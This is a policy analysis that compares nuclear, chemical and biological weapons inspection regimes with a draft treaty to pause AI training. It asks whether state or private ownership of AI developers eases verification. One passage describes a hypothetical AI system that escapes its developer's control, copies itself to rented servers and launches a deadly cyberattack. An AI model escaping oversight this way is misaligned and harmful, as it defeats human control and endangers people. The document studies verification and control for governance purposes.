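Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants, which solves part of the problem that ruined inspection in Soviet whaling. The inspectors come from the nuclear industry, but they have little reason to hide what they find in the other country's plants. The two countries could in theory collude, as Japanese and Soviet whaling observers did. To guard against this, they signed a further agreement with the IAEA in December 1991, and IAEA inspectors now work alongside ABACC's and reach their own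 conclusions.

Inspection has also survived a dispute over secrets. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels, saying it needed to protect their design. The IAEA eventually accepted a compromise that let inspectors check the pipes and the uranium going in and out without a full view of the centrifuges. AI developers would want similar protection for their models and chip designs. This might be harder to provide, because inspectors can weigh uranium, but the difference between permitted and forbidden computing may lie in the software.

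### Ownership, democracy or low rivalry

State ownership cannot explain why Argentina and Brazil changed course, because the states owned the plants when they were secret and when they were open. State ownership probably made opening them easier, though. Alfonsín could invite a foreign president into an enrichment plant without asking a private owner, and nobody could sue him for revealing commercial secrets.

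Democracy is a more plausible cause. The visits began only after both countries had civilian presidents, who had their own reasons for wanting more control over the armed forces. A promise to a neighbour that inspectors could check gave them another argument against officers who wanted a bomb. But the two military governments had already signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, and Brazil's parallel programme continued for years under Sarney. Democracy may have mattered more for moving from cooperation to inspection than for starting to cooperate.

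Low rivalry between Argentina and Brazil probably mattered most. They had not fought each other since the 1850s, and in 1979 they had settled their main dispute, over dams on the Paraná river. Neither had a bomb, so neither risked much if the other cheated for a while. Both had large debts and wanted more trade, and foreign suppliers were reluctant to sell nuclear technology to countries that refused inspections. They founded the Mercosur trade bloc in 1991, the same year as ABACC.

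The superpowers' nuclear programmes were also state-owned, but their rivalry was much more dangerous, and after years of talks they could not agree on even a handful of inspections a year. This suggests that state ownership is not enough to make rivals accept inspectors. The comparison cannot separate the effect of rivalry from that of democracy, though, because the Soviet Union was a dictatorship as well as a rival. In both respects, the United States and China are more like the superpowers than like Argentina and Brazil.

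### What carries over to AI

The moratorium supports part of the case for state ownership. Three leaders could negotiate, and their organisations obeyed direct orders. A president who owned the country's AI developers could probably stop their training runs just as fast, and could invite foreign inspectors in. With private developers, he might need a new law first. State ownership would add less in a country like China, where the government may already be able to give private companies such orders.

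The test moratorium also cost the governments no revenue, because bombs earned nothing, and it may even have saved them money. Argentina and Brazil kept their reactors and enrichment plants and gave up only weapons that neither had built. An AI pause, by contrast, would cost a state that owned a developer the income from future models. The state would probably also face internal lobbying against the pause, since the American weapons laboratories fought hard for testing even though they had no customers to lose.

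The other large difference is that AI training is harder to detect than nuclear testing. The moratorium could begin without inspectors partly because each side expected to notice a large test, and the 1963 treaty succeeded by covering only the tests that instruments could detect from a distance. A training run gives off no such signal. Governments could still base an AI agreement on things that outsiders can see, such as new data centres and their power supplies, but developers could train models in existing buildings, a gap like the one the 1963 treaty left for underground tests.

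Secretly restarting AI training would also need less preparation than secretly restarting nuclear tests. Before the Soviet Union could resume testing, it had to build a test area and manufacture the bombs, which inspectors with enough access might have noticed. A paused AI developer would still be running its data centres, so if its government ordered it to resume, it might only need to move some chips to a new training run, which could take days.

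## Biological and chemical weapons: treaties with state and private factories

Argentina and Brazil could open their nuclear plants without asking a private owner, but many of the factories that could make biological or chemical weapons belong to companies. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it by hiding a weapons programme inside a state enterprise that claimed to do medical work. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, inspectors visit about four industrial plants a week, many of them private, and the American chemical industry supported the treaty. These cases seem to favour private ownership for verification, although private drug companies later fought a plan to add inspectors to the biological treaty.

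### A ban that nobody checked

The biological convention, in force since 1975, bans germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful purpose. A factory may therefore grow a dangerous microbe for a vaccine but not for a weapon. Tucker (1998) writes in *Strengthening the BWC* that the lack of monitoring had reduced the treaty to "a gentleman's agreement". A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, and by 1998 the council had never started an investigation.

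The United States had halted its own weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union was beginning a massive expansion of its programme just as it signed the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Soviet leaders may have thought they were keeping up with the Americans. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas argue, in a history described in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), that American intelligence operatives had spread false stories about a continuing secret programme. Soviet officials apparently believed the stories and increased production of one weapon. The American government controlled its programme and had stopped it, but its rival still did not believe this.

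### Biopreparat

The Soviet government founded Biopreparat in 1973 to run supposedly civilian research institutes and factories under its health ministry. According to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, Biopreparat's real purpose was to manage a secret weapons programme code-named Ferment. David Kelly, a British weapons expert who took part in all the later visits by foreign inspectors, describes what they found in a chapter of VERTIC's *Verification Yearbook 2002*.

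State ownership made it easy to disguise weapons work as vaccine research. Vaccine institutes also need fermenters, dangerous microbes and sealed laboratories, so the buildings revealed little about their purpose. The government owned the institutes, appointed their directors, paid for the work and received the results, and nobody outside the state had a right to see the accounts. An army could also hide a programme inside a private company, but it would need the owners to cooperate as well as its own officials.

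The civilian label also drew attention away from the armed forces. Zilinskas notes that the scientists who later talked revealed only the ostensibly civilian part of the programme, while the defence ministry ran the larger and more important part in strict secrecy.

Western governments had suspected a programme since 1979, when anthrax escaped from a weapons factory in Sverdlovsk. By the mid-1980s they had a lot of intelligence about it, but they did not confront Moscow until Vladimir Pasechnik, a research director at a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late 1989. George Bush and Margaret Thatcher then raised his information directly with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. A second defector, Kantajan Alibekov, had been a deputy director of Biopreparat and knew much more about the whole organisation.

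Biopreparat had existed for 16 years before Pasechnik left. As in Soviet whaling, many insiders knew about the violations long before foreign governments could prove them. The two men who revealed the most had to leave the country to do it, but dictatorship explains that at least as well as state ownership does.

### Why the visits broke down

Gorbachev invited American and British experts to visit Biopreparat in 1990. The two sides then had to negotiate which sites the team would see and for how long, which gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and prepare cover stories. When the team arrived in January 1991, officials kept it out of some laboratories by claiming that the laboratories were under quarantine. At one institute, technical staff admitted to working on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said that a suspicious milling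 machine was for grinding salt. Alibekov, who was on the Soviet side during these visits, later confirmed that the hosts had deceived the team.

| Date | Visitors | Sites | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | American and British | Four Biopreparat institutes | Officials blocked key areas and gave false explanations |
| December 1991 | Soviet | Three US military sites and a government contractor | Visitors saw remains of the pre-1969 programme and claimed it was only mothballed |
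| October 1993 and January 1994 | American and British | Four Russian state sites | Three sites had signs of prohibited work since 1975; hosts kept neighbouring organisations closed |
| February 1994 | Russian | Two Pfizer sites and a US government animal disease centre | Old weapons equipment at one Pfizer site dated from the 1940s |
| March 1994 | Russian | Evans Medical, Liverpool | Company showed that it had done no prohibited work |

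In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. That September, in a joint statement with Britain and the United States, Russia said it had stopped its offensive research. It also agreed to let the other two countries visit any non-military biological site at any time, as long as they respected commercial secrets.

Yeltsin then ordered a Russian commission to investigate Pasechnik's old institute, with American and British observers. The observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched, and the commission concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper. Yeltsin may not have wanted a full answer, or his officials may have refused to give him one. Foreign governments could not easily tell which, so they could not know whether any remaining violation was deliberate or unauthorised.

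Two of the Russian plants on the later visits shared their grounds with other suspicious organisations. Russia insisted on defining each site legally, so that each organisation counted as a separate site. It would open the neighbours only if the visitors gave up other places on their list. A state that owns every organisation on a site can decide where one ends and the next begins. This would also matter in a large data centre shared by several state bodies.

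The process also became less and less like an investigation. Russia demanded a return visit for each inspection of its sites, which allowed it to make accusations too. The Americans and British gave a confidential account of their old weapons programmes, but the Russian account fell well short of what they expected, and Russia never opened its military laboratories. Other disputes with Russia seemed more urgent and easier to solve. Russia's foreign minister wrote to his American counterpart in April 1996 and got no reply.

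By then, the visits had confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites the team saw, and Russia had dismantled some equipment, though Kelly was unsure how much of the change was due to the visits. He also noticed that the Russian sites, which belonged to the government, had clearly prepared for the short-notice visits, while the inspections of private American companies came closer to being true surprises. The comparison involves only a few sites, but the difference is easy to explain, because the warning of a visit to a government-owned site goes to the people who have something to hide.

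### How chemical companies came to accept inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997. It requires governments to destroy their chemical weapons and to declare factories that make or use certain chemicals with both civilian and military applications. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of these factories each year, whether they are state-owned or private.

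This was practical partly because of the nature of the chemical industry. Donald Mahley, an American arms control negotiator, explained in the U.S. State Department's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that a limited number of factories make the chemicals used to make weapons. The chemicals are toxic and corrosive, so those factories need equipment that inspectors can recognise. If a government failed to declare one, the omission would raise questions.

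The industry's cooperation also took years of work. In 1978 the American delegation invited the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, to advise it during the negotiations. Companies in Europe, Japan and Australia advised their own governments. Tucker attributes the association's "unqualified support" to this early involvement, and he considers that support crucial to the Senate's approval of the treaty. According to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, the association's 193 members owned more than 90 per cent of US capacity to make basic chemicals.

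The companies also had a commercial motive, because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined. FAS's *Business backs the CWC* quotes a letter from the association's president warning the Senate that American companies could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in foreign sales if the United States stayed out. Both documents come from a campaign to ratify the treaty, so they show the industry's support at its strongest. The record of an April 1997 Senate hearing, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, also lists business witnesses from outside the large chemical companies, and some owners of smaller firms complained about the burden.

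Companies needed to know that inspectors would not take their trade secrets. From the late 1980s, governments held trial inspections at working chemical plants to find out what inspectors needed to see. Negotiators developed a procedure called managed access, in which inspectors and their hosts agree how much of a sensitive area the inspectors will see. Managers may turn off computers, lock up documents, cover equipment and say where inspectors may take samples. In return, the hosts must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in another way.

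The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on confidential information is an integral part of the treaty, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33*. The U.S. Code generally exempts confidential business information collected under the treaty from freedom-of-information requests. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the U.S. Commerce Department, advises companies to identify their secrets before inspectors arrive.

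Private ownership slowed the start of inspections in the United States. The government had to write regulations before companies could declare their factories, and Disarmament Diplomacy calculated that ratification and the first declarations would take nearly seven years in all. European governments complained that their companies were receiving close to 60 per cent of industry inspections in the meantime. A state that owned its chemical plants could have declared them faster. ICCA, the international association of chemical industry bodies, has asked for controls to apply universally, so that no country's companies carry more of the burden than their competitors.

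Inspections are now routine. The OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections in 2024, which took 2,223 inspector-days, or about 11 per inspection (OPCW, 2025). Of the 200 inspections, 137 were at ordinary chemical plants outside the treaty's three lists of controlled chemicals. China had its 500th industry inspection that year, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) calls for restoring the number of inspections to 241 a year.

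These numbers show that companies can tolerate international inspections, but they are weaker evidence that inspectors can catch a determined government. The OPCW had been trying since 2014 to find out whether Syria had declared its whole weapons programme, and it still had unresolved questions when the Syrian president fled in December 2024. Any member may request a challenge inspection of a place where it suspects a violation, but none did in 2024.

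### The drug companies and the rejected protocol

In 1995 members of the biological convention began negotiating a supplementary agreement, or protocol, that would give the treaty its own inspectors. Under the early proposals, countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. Inspectors could visit some of these sites to check the declarations and could investigate suspected violations anywhere.

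The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), which represents the largest US drug companies, wanted a much narrower system. PhRMA would accept only challenge inspections, and only if three-quarters of a governing council found probable cause to suspect a violation. It also wanted each company to have the final say over which information was secret.

The companies had valuable secrets to protect. Tucker reports that the DNA sequences in one microbe, engineered to make human insulin, had been valued at more than $1 billion. A company accused of making germ weapons might also lose its good reputation, even if inspectors later cleared it.

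In 1994, Pfizer was so worried about its secrets that it admitted the Russian visitors only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have harmed Pfizer's commercial interests, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry and made it more hostile. The visit to Evans Medical went smoothly, with government advisers helping the company handle requests for access. Preparation may explain part of the difference, though Evans packaged vaccines that another agency had made and may have had fewer secrets.

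The drug companies did not oppose all inspections. PhRMA and the biotechnology industry's association had supported ratification of the chemical treaty. Tucker thinks the White House made matters worse by largely excluding drug companies from the biological talks, after chemical companies had spent years advising negotiators. In a joint paper from about 2000, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2016) put online, PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists discussed how to adapt managed access to biological sites. CSIS, a Washington think tank, later recruited more than a dozen industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections.

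The US government was also divided. The Defense, Energy and Commerce departments wanted limited inspections, partly to protect military programmes and research on defences against germ weapons. The National Security Council staff wanted stronger ones. The deadlock lasted three years, until a compromise in January 1998 ruled out random visits but required countries to accept some visits to clarify their declarations. Seachrist reports that industry leaders wrote to senior officials to oppose even these clarification visits.

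On 25 July 2001, Mahley told the other countries that the United States rejected the draft and that no changes could fix it. He estimated that the United States alone had thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of relevant sites. He argued that inspectors would see only a small and almost random selection of sites, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating. He also argued that visits would endanger business secrets and American research on biological defence, which was more extensive than the research any other participant had described.

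When journalists asked about the drug companies the same day, Mahley denied that their lobbying had decided the matter (U.S. State Department, *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). A government that had given in to lobbyists would probably have denied it too, so his answer is weak evidence by itself. Kelly thought the reaction of Pfizer and the wider industry contributed to the rejection, and Mahley's own reasons included protecting business secrets.

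But the military and intelligence reasons were probably more important. The Defense Department had resisted intrusive inspections for years, and it and the Central Intelligence Agency had secret biodefence projects that inspectors might have exposed. Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced useful or complete information. If officials believed this, the industry's support would not have saved the protocol.

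The companies' influence may have been mainly indirect. Their demands helped weaken the inspections, which made it easier for officials to argue that inspections would not catch anyone. American officials still decided how much weight to give those demands.

Removing private drug companies would not have ended the opposition to inspection, because other governments resisted it without a comparable private lobby. Russia opposed random visits, and China, Russia and Pakistan wanted tighter limits on what inspectors could see. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* describes hard-line members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, as "no keener on a protocol" than the United States seemed to be.

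Specialists in Britain strongly disputed the American assessment. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) calls the decision "a huge mistake" in its full title. James Leonard, a former ambassador, had told Congress earlier that month that completing the protocol would improve American security despite its flaws (introduction to Mahley, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001). The talks collapsed anyway. The treaty's members set up a new working group in 2022 with verification on its agenda, but Dando and Whitby (2024) consider rapid progress unlikely.

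### A separate party and a lobby

The two treaties differ mainly for reasons other than ownership. Relevant biological sites are much more numerous than relevant chemical plants and harder to distinguish from ordinary facilities. Governments also agreed on the biological treaty when Moscow was refusing inspectors, but completed the chemical treaty after the Cold War.

Russia declared a large state-owned stock of chemical weapons, and OPCW inspectors verified its destruction. Over some of the same years, Russia kept foreigners out of its military biological laboratories. The state controlled both the stockpile and the laboratories, so ownership cannot explain the difference in access. Chemical weapons were covered by a detailed treaty with its own inspectors, which probably made a large difference, although the inspectors could verify only the weapons that Russia had declared.

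Private ownership can still help inspectors because a company's interests differ from the government's. Pfizer, for example, could refuse visitors that its government had agreed to admit. A private company also has its own staff, a reputation to lose and records that the government did not write. In the 1990s, records helped UN inspectors in Iraq discover that the country had imported 17 tons of material for growing bacteria that it could not account for. The programme belonged to the state, but the foreign sellers would have had their own invoices.

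This advantage, like a company's ability to refuse a secret order, depends on the company being free to disagree with its government, and a company that relies on military contracts may not be. But a company with that freedom can also lobby against inspections, as the drug industry did while its government was still deciding its position.

Frontier AI developers resemble chemical companies in that they use a limited number of large, recognisable sites, but their most valuable secrets are more like those of drug companies. A trained model's parameters can fit on a few disks, and a thief who copied them would have most of what the developer had spent a fortune to produce. Private developers would therefore have good reasons to resist inspectors who could reach the models themselves, and a state that owned its developer would have the same secrets to protect. Managed access worked for chemical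 plants partly because companies helped design and test it before governments signed the treaty. Governments that want a pause could start similar trials in data centres now, with both private and state-owned developers.

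## A draft treaty to halt AI training, applied to state-owned and private developers

Governments that wanted inspectors in data centres could start from a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which has fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to prevent superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely. Under the draft, companies keep their chips and data centres, so it can apply to both private and state-owned developers. State ownership would help a government carry out most of the measures quickly, but would remove some of the evidence a rival could use to check that the government had done so.

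The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. They would form an Executive Council, which could add members later and could act only if all its members agreed. A technical body under a director-general would coordinate the inspections and propose changes to the limits.

### Limits on training

| Size of training run (operations) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
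| 10^22 to 10^24 | Developer submits code and data; American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve in writing |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Above 10^23, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The ban starts at 10^24 operations, which is a tenth of the European Union's threshold for extra duties and a hundredth of the frontier training run in the earlier example. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the agreement would have forbidden it. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train them much further.

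The drafters set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. They describe their numbers as guesses that negotiators should revise. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles or medicine.

A low limit leaves little time to catch a violation. The draft's standard unit is the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second. On the drafters' fairly optimistic assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 of these chips would pass 10^24 operations in under three hours, and 10^26 in about 12 days. Monthly inspections could miss a forbidden run, so large data centres would need continuous monitoring, which the draft requires.

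Owning a developer helps a government enforce these limits, because it can order a training run to stop, as leaders ordered a stop to tests in the nuclear test moratorium. The government can also tell the developer's managers to hand over the training code, data and logs that inspectors have to see. A private developer would hold these records itself and might go to court to protect them.

State ownership creates a conflict of interest in interpreting the treaty's limits. Council members can veto the technical body's exemptions, so an American or Chinese government that owned a developer would help decide which of its own projects counted as safe. China Tobacco has the same conflict when it helps write the rules on cigarettes. A private developer would at least have to persuade its government to argue on its behalf.

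### Counting the chips

The draft covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. Within 120 days, every country would have to house these groups in declared buildings and submit a register of the type, number and location of the chips. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

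Under the draft treaty, most large private data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters of chips might have to send them to a monitored building and use them remotely. If the US government took the chips instead, the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners. A government that already owned its AI developer could count and move the chips without paying anyone.

A state's register of its own property is weak evidence by itself, so a rival would look for records that the state did not write. For a private developer, these include the chip seller's invoices, electricity bills and, if the company is publicly traded, audited accounts. Some of this evidence would also exist for a state-owned developer. Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, so foreign companies would have records of many of a state's chip purchases.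 Satellites can also spot a very large data centre and its power lines, whoever owns them.

A wholly state-owned developer probably wouldn't write accounts for outside investors. Sber would, because shareholders other than the state own nearly half of it. There would also be no foreign invoices if a state bought its AI chips from its own factories, and Scher and colleagues note that China has an emerging chip industry. A rival might then care more about who owned the chip maker than who owned the developer.

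Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that gathering chips in fewer places would make verification easier, and that this benefit depends mainly on where the chips are rather than who owns or uses them. A government can get companies to keep their chips in a few large buildings without buying the companies. Cloud computing already works this way, with many customers renting chips in the same data centre.

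### Checking what the chips are doing

The draft allows developers to keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish that from training. Scher and Thiergart surveyed the possible methods and estimated in 2024 that most needed years of development.

| Method | Time needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registering and counting chips | Under a year | Entry to the building |
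| Joint checks on everything that enters or leaves | Under two years | Posts at the entrances |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Short; needs small changes to existing equipment | Entry to the building, but not the code |
| Secure processor in a tamper-proof case beside each chip | Two to three years | Temporary access to every chip |
| Chips that report their own location | Two to four years | No regular visits |
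| Repeating a sample of the declared work | Unclear; needs a data centre that both sides trust | Code and data |

Slowing the connections between groups of chips looks like the best option if governments need something soon. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model. Running a text model for customers requires much less traffic between chips. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. This would hinder some permitted uses, such as generating video, and might fail if developers invented a training method that needed less traffic.

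The more advanced methods have developed slowly. A year after that survey, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure chips and thought the chips would take another two to five years. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) still describes the work as early and wants it to move beyond prototypes to equipment that can withstand attacks by states. All three works come from the same institute, and Barnett helped draft the treaty, so they are not independent assessments. But the institute wants governments to adopt such an agreement, so it has little reason to exaggerate how far off the technology is.

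Until better methods exist, the draft relies heavily on inspectors and cameras inside data centres. If these could not show what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. State-owned and private developers would both have a reason to let inspectors in, because they earn nothing from chips that are switched off, but both would also worry about exposing their secrets and their customers' data.

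The main difference comes from military work. The draft allows lighter inspection at sites sensitive for national security, with less access for foreigners and more automatic monitoring. The drafters admit that other countries may consider this unfair. A government could probably claim lighter inspection more easily for a developer that was part of the state, although a private company with military contracts might get it too. But automatic monitoring is the least developed part of the system, so for the next few years a developer that shared a building with the military might have to choose between admitting foreigners and shutting down its chips.

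### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as computing, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. They use an estimate that the number needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations three years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations today. Barnett cites estimates as high as a sixtyfold fall in one year, which would make the limit far too loose almost immediately.

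The restrictions would cover research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, spreads training across many small sites, or improves AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Each country would need an agency to enforce the rules. American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers and might place auditors in some organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so the number of people to watch is manageable.

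A state employer could give its researchers other work and keep paying them. Governments founded the International Science and Technology Center in 1994 for a similar purpose, to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. A private developer might dismiss researchers whose work had become illegal, and some would look for jobs in countries outside the agreement. A government could also pay these people to stay, but it would have to set up a programme first.

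State employment would make the research limits harder for foreigners to check. Barnett warns that governments that keep inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them out of classified research programmes. Rivals would need reassurance even if no such programme existed. Barnett also thinks a government might struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme unnoticed, because there are so few. Their departure from a private company would be conspicuous, but outsiders would have less to notice if the researchers already worked for the state.

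### Inspections and staff who report violations

A country that suspected a secret violation could ask for a challenge inspection. Once the Council approved it, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. Both the host and the accuser would have to accept the inspectors.

Under the draft, however, the Council could approve an inspection only by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by relying on each country's own intelligence services. The technical body would also have to give both governments everything it learned.

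A private developer might refuse to admit inspectors even if its government agrees to let them in, as Pfizer did until the US vice-president intervened. State ownership removes that obstacle, but the government itself can still refuse, and a rival state has more reason to fear that refusal. State ownership also makes surprise inspections harder, as it did at the Russian biological sites, because the government that receives notice of an inspection also owns the site. A friendly official might warn a private company too, but would have to decide to help it cheat.

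Secrecy law would probably hinder inspections more at a state-owned developer than at a private one. Private companies protect their secrets mainly through contracts and trade-secret law, and a government could pass a law that gives inspectors access. At a state-owned developer, the same information might be an official secret, which staff could go to prison for revealing. The government could exempt disclosures to inspectors from secrecy law, but it would choose which ones.

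State programmes can still be inspected. In the first few years after the START nuclear treaty took effect in 1994, the United States and the Soviet Union's successor states carried out hundreds of inspections of nuclear forces that belonged entirely to governments. But the inspectors mostly counted missiles and warheads, which are easier to recognise than a forbidden kind of computing.

Staff may know about violations that inspectors never see, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes to be effective. The draft treaty protects employees, contractors and public officials who report violations in good faith. Governments would have to prevent anyone from dismissing, prosecuting or imprisoning them for reporting. Confidentiality clauses in their contracts would have no force, and other countries would offer them and their families asylum.

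The draft's whistleblower protections would help staff at private developers more than staff at state-owned ones. If a private company sacked someone for reporting a breach the government had not authorised, the government would have its own reasons to punish the company. At a state-owned developer, the employer and the prosecutor may both answer to the same leader. The draft cancels confidentiality clauses but does not mention official secrecy laws, so an employee would have to trust the government not to use them. Mistreating a whistleblower would violate the treaty, but the United States and China could each block a Council decision against itself.

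Existing laws cover only part of this. The European Union's AI Act, for example, protects people who report breaches of that act, but a pause agreement would need its own whistleblower protections. Governments could also pay people for reporting, though Scher and colleagues recognise that other countries might see this as paying their citizens to betray them.

It is hard to know how many people would come forward. The drafters expect that some staff on a secret project would be afraid of superintelligence. The statement that more than 1,200 AI employees signed in July 2026 shows many people in the industry are worried, but signing a public letter with colleagues is much safer than exposing a secret government project. Vladimir Pasechnik revealed what he knew about Biopreparat only after leaving the Soviet Union.

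### Responses to a violation

A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, other countries could take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice but would have to surrender or disable its large groups of chips.

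If a private developer broke the limit, its government could stop the run and prosecute the managers before any other country had to act. A government that owned the developer could dismiss the managers just as quickly, but a rival country would find it harder to believe that the government had not known about the breach. The same problem appeared in the earlier breach calculation.

| Measure | How state ownership helps | How state ownership hurts |
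|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Government can stop a run by order | Owner helps interpret the limit for its own developer |
| Chip register | Faster, with no compensation to pay | Fewer records from outside the state |
| Monitoring of chip use | Little difference | Easier to claim lighter inspection for security reasons |
| Limits on research | Staff can move to other work | Classified research is harder to check |
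| Challenge inspections | No company can refuse entry | Government has advance notice of visits to its own site |
| Reports by staff | Little difference | Employer and prosecutor may answer to the same leader |
| Response to a violation | Owner can dismiss managers | Rival is less likely to believe the breach was unauthorised |

Scher and colleagues name secret state-backed projects inside member countries as one of two main threats to the agreement, along with countries that stay outside it. In 2025, they thought that large secret state facilities probably did not exist, but that governments might build them as they came to see AI as more important.

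The threat of a secret project depends more on a government's intentions than on who owns the country's known developers. A government with only private developers could still fund one. A state that opened its main AI institute to inspectors would prove only that the institute was complying. A reliable count of all the country's chips would be more reassuring, and governments could attempt one whether developers were state-owned or private.

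### Enforcement against a large power

One objection is that nobody could enforce a pause on the United States or China, and the draft's own precedents for forceful action support this. They include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, all against countries without nuclear weapons. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. Bombing a Chinese or American data centre could start a nuclear war, and either country could veto a penalty the Council proposed for it. The draft calls on countries not to retaliate against justified strikes, but a nuclear power would be unlikely to accept that.

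Barnett replies that leaders worried enough to stop their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the agreement on others. This is plausible for sanctions on smaller countries. It is less convincing for enforcement between the United States and China, because a leader who accepts the financial cost of stopping domestic developers might still refuse to attack a nuclear power when doing so could kill millions of people. Later leaders might also be less worried.

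A better reply is that two large powers can hold each other to an agreement if each threatens to resume training when the other does, as Kennedy resumed nuclear testing within weeks of the Soviet Union doing so. This threat should work if neither side can gain much before the other responds.

AI may not meet that condition. Barnett explains that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted a model, because ordinary training produces many copies, and even the largest openly published models take up only about a terabyte. If a secret run produced a model with a decisive military advantage, the other side could not remove that advantage by ending the agreement. Enforcement between large powers therefore depends on detecting a forbidden run before it finishes. A state that owns its developer could make detection easier by letting foreign inspectors stay in its data centres, but a government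 could also require private companies to do the same.

### Two governments that consolidate before they agree

Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which governments consolidate AI development before they agree to slow it. In the late 2020s, AI systems take over much of AI research. The US and Chinese governments each consolidate their AI companies and launch national projects, because they expect large economic and military effects. Then one system escapes its developer's control, copies itself to rented servers and carries out a cyberattack that causes hundreds of deaths. Both governments would like to stop, but each fears that the other will race ahead. They agree to limit new training runs, and they need verification to make the agreement work.

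The governments in this story consolidate their AI companies to compete, and only a disaster makes them slow down. Negotiations might be simpler with one national project on each side, but the two sides still do not trust each other. The story does not specify whether the states would own the consolidated companies or only direct them.

In another of Scher and Thiergart's scenarios, an American company working with the US government builds a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war unless American development slows, and the two countries reach a mostly one-sided agreement under which China monitors the United States. The US government does not have to buy the company first. In both scenarios, the governments negotiate out of fear. Scher and Thiergart present the scenarios as plausible rather than as predictions, so they provide little evidence about which is more likely.

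### Keeping the option to stop

Barnett asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they decide to do so later. He lists 15 developments that could make this much harder or impossible, and rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. The list helps show how far state ownership could preserve governments' ability to restrain AI, although the paper is not about ownership.

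Ownership most directly affects two of the reversible developments. AI companies may become powerful enough to block restrictions, and states may refuse international inspection. If a state bought the companies, the ministry in charge of them might simply oppose restrictions in their place. The government could also be more reluctant to admit inspectors if it ran research programmes itself.

The five that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse are technical. Developers may keep finding more efficient training methods, or invent a new kind of AI that needs much less computing. They may create a catastrophically dangerous model, publish it, or release one that can survive without human help. A cautious owner could keep a dangerous model from being published, but so could a law, and owners are not always cautious. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has given away many of its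 models. An owner could also slow the spread of better training methods by telling its researchers to stop publishing them, but a government racing for military advantage might keep using them in secret.

Governments can also make a future pause harder. Barnett warns that states expecting restrictions may stockpile chips beforehand, or keep many chips in military data centres that they do not want foreigners to see. A state with its own developer could readily use such a stockpile. If a government bought a developer to prepare for a pause, a rival could therefore suspect that it planned to break the agreement.

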